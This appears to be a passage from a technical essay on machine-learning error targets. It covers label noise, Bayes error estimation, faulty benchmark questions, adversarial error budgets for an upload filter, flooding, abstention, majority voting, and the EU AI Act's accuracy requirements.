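The developer does not know the noise rate in advance. The most direct way to estimate it is to have careful people relabel a random sample. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, they would find about 30 wrong labels, which puts the rate between roughly 2% and 4% with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 12,000 photographs.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method that takes less work on ten popular collections of images, text and audio. They had a model predict the label of each example without having trained on it, and flagged the examples where it most strongly favoured a different label. For most collections, five online workers then looked at every flagged example, and for the two largest they looked at a sample. A label counted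 as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for a large collection of sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet. These are lower limits, because nobody checked the labels that weren't flagged.

It matters that the model had not trained on the examples it was checking. Once a model has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label confidently and with a small loss, so neither measure reveals the mistake. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) shows how to detect such mistakes from the gradient, which describes how the parameters would have to change to fit a label better. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the gradient but leaves its pattern intact, and the method uses that pattern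 to identify the mistake. It needs no clean labels or further training, but in one set of tests the noise rate it found was only 54–96% of the true rate.

Automatic checks for label errors fail when the mistakes are common and consistent, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports for a benchmark of scanned documents. A model trained on the labels learns the mistaken convention and predicts it with high confidence, so it doesn't flag the mistakes. A model that wasn't trained on the collection is a better check. The manual review of the benchmark took seven people about two years.

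Relabelling can correct a careless mistake, but it doesn't help when nobody can classify the picture. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the workers rejected, only 1,428 had a clear replacement. Another 597 pictures showed both of the suggested categories, and for the rest the workers saw neither or could not agree.

Ambiguous pictures contribute to the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates it from disagreement between annotators, without training a model. With two categories, let p(x) be the probability that input x belongs to the first. The best possible classifier picks the more likely category and is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. For example, if annotators all agree on 90 of 100 pictures and split 70 to 30 on each of the other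 ten, the estimate is 3%.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, Ishida and colleagues estimated an error floor of 3.48% for a two-category version of the task. An ordinary network had an error of 3.85%, so there was little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, one network's test error was below the estimated floor, which should be impossible. They attribute this mainly to a difference in how the labels were made. The new annotators, whose labels were used to estimate the floor, had seen only the shrunken 32 × 32 pictures, while the original labels came from searches for full-size ones. When they scored the network against the new annotators' labels, its error was about equal to the floor or slightly above it. An estimated floor therefore applies only to labels made in the same way.

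The estimate of the lowest possible error also depends on the number of annotators. With one label per picture, it is always zero because there is no disagreement. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average, and that with about 50 labels per picture it is too low by at most 0.28 percentage points for a two-category CIFAR-10. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the best network's error on this task was only 0.05%, so the estimate can't show whether that network has reached the lowest possible error.

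Using a model's own probabilities instead of annotators is riskier. Ishida and colleagues found that this usually underestimates the error floor because networks are overconfident. Calibration, which adjusts the probabilities until they match observed frequencies, does not guarantee a good estimate. If two categories are equally common, a model that answers "50%" for every picture is perfectly calibrated, yet it implies a Bayes error of 50% even when the categories never overlap. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration gives a reliable estimate with enough data, provided that the original probabilities rank the inputs correctly.

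Faulty questions can account for much of a language model's measured error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every one on which at least one of several models disagreed with the official answer. They estimated that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. Harder tests can have a larger share of faulty questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version.

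The share of faulty questions in a benchmark does not translate directly into a minimum error, because a model can still pass some of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reported flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that a model had often failed. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer set's tasks were broken. Models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of its tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

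Reviewers can save work by concentrating on suspicious items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag them. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The 3% among unflagged items still matters when measuring an error rate of 1%.

The photograph developer estimated a noise rate of 3%, so a training error below 3% means the network has fitted some wrong labels. At 1%, for instance, it disagrees with only 500 labels, so it has fitted at least 1,000 of the 1,500 wrong ones. At 3% or more, it may still have fitted wrong labels, because some of its errors may be on rare but correctly labelled pictures. If the relabelled sample came from the training set, the developer can check more directly by counting how many of its 30 or so wrong labels the network reproduces.

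### Pricing the mistakes

For the holiday sorter, the expected correction time is the error rate times the number of pictures times the time it takes to fix one mistake. At a test error of 2%, a user with 5,000 pictures finds 100 in the wrong folder. Moving them takes about eight minutes at five seconds each. Halving the error would save each user about four minutes, which hardly justifies much work for a small service. For a service with a million such users, it would save about 70,000 hours in total. Suppose this service is small and the developer settles on 2%, measured against correct labels.

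The filter needs more than one error target. Suppose it receives a million pictures a day, of which 10,000 are prohibited, and senders have altered 1,000 of those to get them past the filter. If the filter misses 2% of the unaltered prohibited pictures and 40% of the altered ones, it lets through 180 and 400, or 580 in all. Halving the error rate on unaltered pictures would stop another 90 a day, while halving the rate on altered ones would stop another 200. But a test on pictures collected before the filter existed, when nobody had a reason to alter them, would measure only the 2% error rate.

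The developer should therefore set a separate target for adversarial error. If the service can tolerate 250 prohibited pictures a day, the developer could aim to miss 1% of the unaltered ones and 16% of the altered ones, which would let through 90 unaltered and 160 altered pictures. The developer also needs to limit how many pictures the filter wrongly blocks. Blocking 1% of the 990,000 permitted uploads would mean 9,900 complaints a day.

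An adversarial error target means little without a description of what the attacker may do. Much of the research on adversarial error limits how far each pixel value may change, but someone evading a filter can also crop a picture, mirror it or cover part of it with text. The number of attempts also matters. If each altered picture has a 16% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, someone who can try ten pictures has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting attempts may then be easier than improving the network.

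### What a test can confirm

A target is useful only if the developer can tell whether the network meets it. By the 3/N rule, a network that makes no mistakes in N independent tests has an error rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues' network made no mistakes in 20 million tests on the spheres, so its limit is 1.5 in 10 million. One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N. To confirm an error rate below one in a million, a developer needs three million tests without a mistake, each with a reliable label.

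The holiday sorter's target is much easier to check. If it makes 45 mistakes on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures, its measured error is 1.5%, and the 95% upper limit is about 1.9%. That limit is valid only if the pictures are independent. If they come from only 30 holidays, many will be near-duplicates, and the true uncertainty will be larger. The developer should also keep pictures from the same holiday out of the training set.

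If 3% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect sorter will seem to make about 90 mistakes in 3,000 pictures. Subtracting 3% would correct for this only if the labelling mistakes had no pattern a network could learn. Northcutt and colleagues found that they often have one. On mislabelled test images, larger networks predicted the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent. The developer should therefore correct the test labels before comparing networks, which takes much less work than correcting all 50,000 training labels.

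Testers have to attack the filter to measure its adversarial error. Suppose they alter 1,000 prohibited pictures and 130 get through. They can then be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than about 15% of the time, which meets the target of 16% for this attack. A better attack may succeed more often, so the developer should aim well below 16% and repeat the test when new attacks appear.

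### When to stop training

Relabelling comes before deciding when to stop, because it lowers the error floor. If half of the flagged labels are wrong, as in Northcutt and colleagues' average, people would have to check about 3,000 pictures to find all 1,500 wrong labels. If only a fifth are wrong, as on CIFAR-10, they would have to check 7,500. With five people spending ten seconds on each picture, this takes roughly 40 to 100 hours of work, compared with about 690 for the whole collection. Flagging will miss some mistakes. If it finds 80% of them, 300 wrong labels remain, and the noise rate falls from 3% to 0.6%.

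Deleting the flagged pictures without looking at them would take even less work, but a model can also flag pictures just because they are rare. The developer might then remove the only examples of a kind of scene the network has to recognise.

The usual way to handle the remaining noise is early stopping. The developer measures the network's performance on held-out pictures after each pass through the data and keeps the version that did best. The right measure is ordinary error on clean labels for the holiday sorter and adversarial error for the filter. Adversarial error can start rising before ordinary error does, as it did in Peng and Yang's experiment with cars.

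One weakness of early stopping is that the best number of passes through the data can vary between runs, because it depends on chance factors such as the order in which the network sees the examples. Other methods, known as regularisation, make the data harder to fit, for example by penalising large weights. They can improve accuracy, but they don't let the developer hold the training loss at a chosen level.

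Flooding does. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed replacing the training loss J with

J̃ = |J − b| + b,

where b is the flood level. While the loss is above b, this changes nothing. When it falls below b, the gradient reverses and training pushes the loss back up. The loss then hovers around b while the parameters keep changing, and the researchers hope that the network drifts towards settings that work better on new data. The change takes one line of code.

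The table shows their results for artificial data in which two categories form interlocking spirals. The last column lists the calculated average loss for a model that uses the true rule and the noise rate but fits none of the wrong labels. For two categories and a noise rate η, this loss is −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η).

| Wrong labels | Accuracy, trained to the end | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, flooding | Chosen flood level | Loss with no wrong label fitted |
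|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 82.4% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Flooding helped more when there was more noise, and the best flood level rose with the noise rate. The best level stayed below the calculated loss, perhaps because a network with only 100 training examples per category fits some of the noise even at its best. The gains were smaller on five standard image collections with their original labels. The best result for each collection used flooding, but flooding seldom raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was from 88.1% to 89.6%.

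For the holiday sorter, with ten categories and 3% noise spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the same calculation gives about 0.20. This is a reasonable starting point for the flood level, but the developer should choose the final value by its results on held-out pictures.

However, a flood level does not determine the training error. A network that fits all 50,000 labels, including the wrong ones, with 82% confidence also has a loss of 0.20. In Ishida and colleagues' image experiments, the network often still had zero training error at the best flood level. Flooding may keep a network from becoming overconfident, but the network can still fit the wrong labels. The researchers measured accuracy and loss, not adversarial error, so their results are better evidence for the holiday sorter than for the filter.

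### When the target is out of reach

The filter may miss its target for adversarial error however the developer trains it. In Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial error stayed above 40% even with extra data. Those experiments used ten categories and a particular attack, so the filter's error could be quite different, but 16% would be ambitious.

Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a wider network would add little to the holiday sorter's ordinary accuracy if its training already stops early. The filter would gain more from a wider network, since robustness usually improves with size. More data can also help, but the new labels should be cleaner than the old ones, or the network may memorise more mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

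Abstaining means passing doubtful pictures to a person. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a human check, abstaining is worthwhile when the network's chance of being wrong on a picture is above 10%. Suppose three quarters of the holiday sorter's mistakes are among the 5% of pictures it is least sure about. Putting those pictures into an "unsorted" folder lowers the error on the rest from 2% to about 0.5%. By leaving out ambiguous pictures, abstaining can even lower the error on the rest below the Bayes error for the full set, which no increase in network size can do.

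The method depends on good confidence estimates, and a network that has fitted its training labels exactly tends to be overconfident. The developer should therefore set the threshold on held-out pictures. The method offers much less protection against attackers, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the quadratic network did on the two spheres.

Redundancy means asking a model the same question more than once. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a language model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

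They gave every move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, together with the strategy and the current position of the disks. They repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers to a given question are the same, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

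1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. With this lead, the system completed all the moves without a mistake. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks need few extra votes.

Voting works only if the right answer is likelier than any wrong one on every move, and high average accuracy does not ensure this. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move. The vote then has a 23% chance of getting that move right with k = 3, and a 12% chance with k = 5. More votes make the result worse here because they make the model's most common answer more likely to win.

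Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of shared errors: without precautions, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. They removed many of these double errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had more often gone wrong in those answers. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also has a known strategy and a single correct next move, whereas many real tasks are hard to divide into steps that small.

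An image classifier usually gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so running it again doesn't help. The developer could instead train a second network and block a picture if either network flags it. If each network misses 40% of altered pictures and their failures are independent, both miss only 16%, which is the filter's target. But networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, as they do in Frei and colleagues' theorem. If 80% of the altered pictures that fool the first network also fool the second, the pair still misses 32%. An attacker who knows about both networks can search for changes that fool both. The second network also wrongly blocks some pictures that the first would allow.

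With a shared failure rate of 32% and 1% of unaltered prohibited pictures getting through, the service would let in about 410 prohibited pictures a day instead of 250. It could pay for more human review, limit how often people can upload, or accept the higher number. Training the network until it fits every label would not bring the number down to 250 and could well raise it.

### The case for aiming at zero

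In some uses, a single mistake can ruin the whole result. The Towers of Hanoi is a harmless example, but the same can be true of medical and transport systems. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, confirming this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so designers also have to rely on analysis and independent backups. Zero dangerous failures is a sensible target for the whole system in these cases, even though nobody can show by testing that a network has reached zero.

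An average target can also hide a group that the network always gets wrong. If one kind of scene makes up 2% of holiday pictures, the sorter could misfile every picture of it and still meet its target of 2%. The developer can set a separate limit for each important group, but this requires enough test pictures. A random test of 3,000 pictures would contain only about 60 from this group, and even a perfect score would show only that the group's error rate is below about 5%. Because rare examples resemble wrong labels, early stopping may leave these pictures unfitted. People should look at the unfitted pictures before the developer treats them as noise.

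Tolerating errors can also become an excuse for ignoring real failures. Language-model developers had largely stopped using tests such as GSM8K once scores reached about 95%, assuming the rest was label noise. Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of their benchmarks. But after they removed or corrected those questions, on most of the benchmarks no model they tested could answer every remaining question. Some failures had a clear pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. An estimate of the noise rate therefore doesn't justify ignoring the remaining mistakes, because it doesn't identify which ones come from faulty questions.

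An exact fit to clean labels may not reduce ordinary accuracy, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the original CIFAR-10 labels. If relabelling removes nearly all the mistakes, the holiday sorter can safely train to zero training error as long as its held-out error doesn't rise. The filter still needs to be tested against attacks, since longer training can reduce robustness even when every label is correct.

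These arguments support a low test error, separate error limits for rare groups and better labels, but not fitting labels that are known to be wrong. All three goals are compatible with a training error above zero on noisy data.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but the Act does not set a numerical error rate. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article covers deliberate attacks separately from ordinary errors and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It also mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness.

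Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test sets for high-risk systems to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", given their purpose. This favours correcting wrong labels over tolerating them, but it doesn't require a model to fit every label.

The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Neither a holiday-photo sorter nor an ordinary upload filter is on the list, so Articles 10 and 15 would probably not apply to them. For a listed system, the word "appropriate" leaves the provider to choose and justify a target. The provider would need to document much the same things as the photograph developer: the noise rate, the cost of mistakes, the attacks it tested and the limits of those tests.
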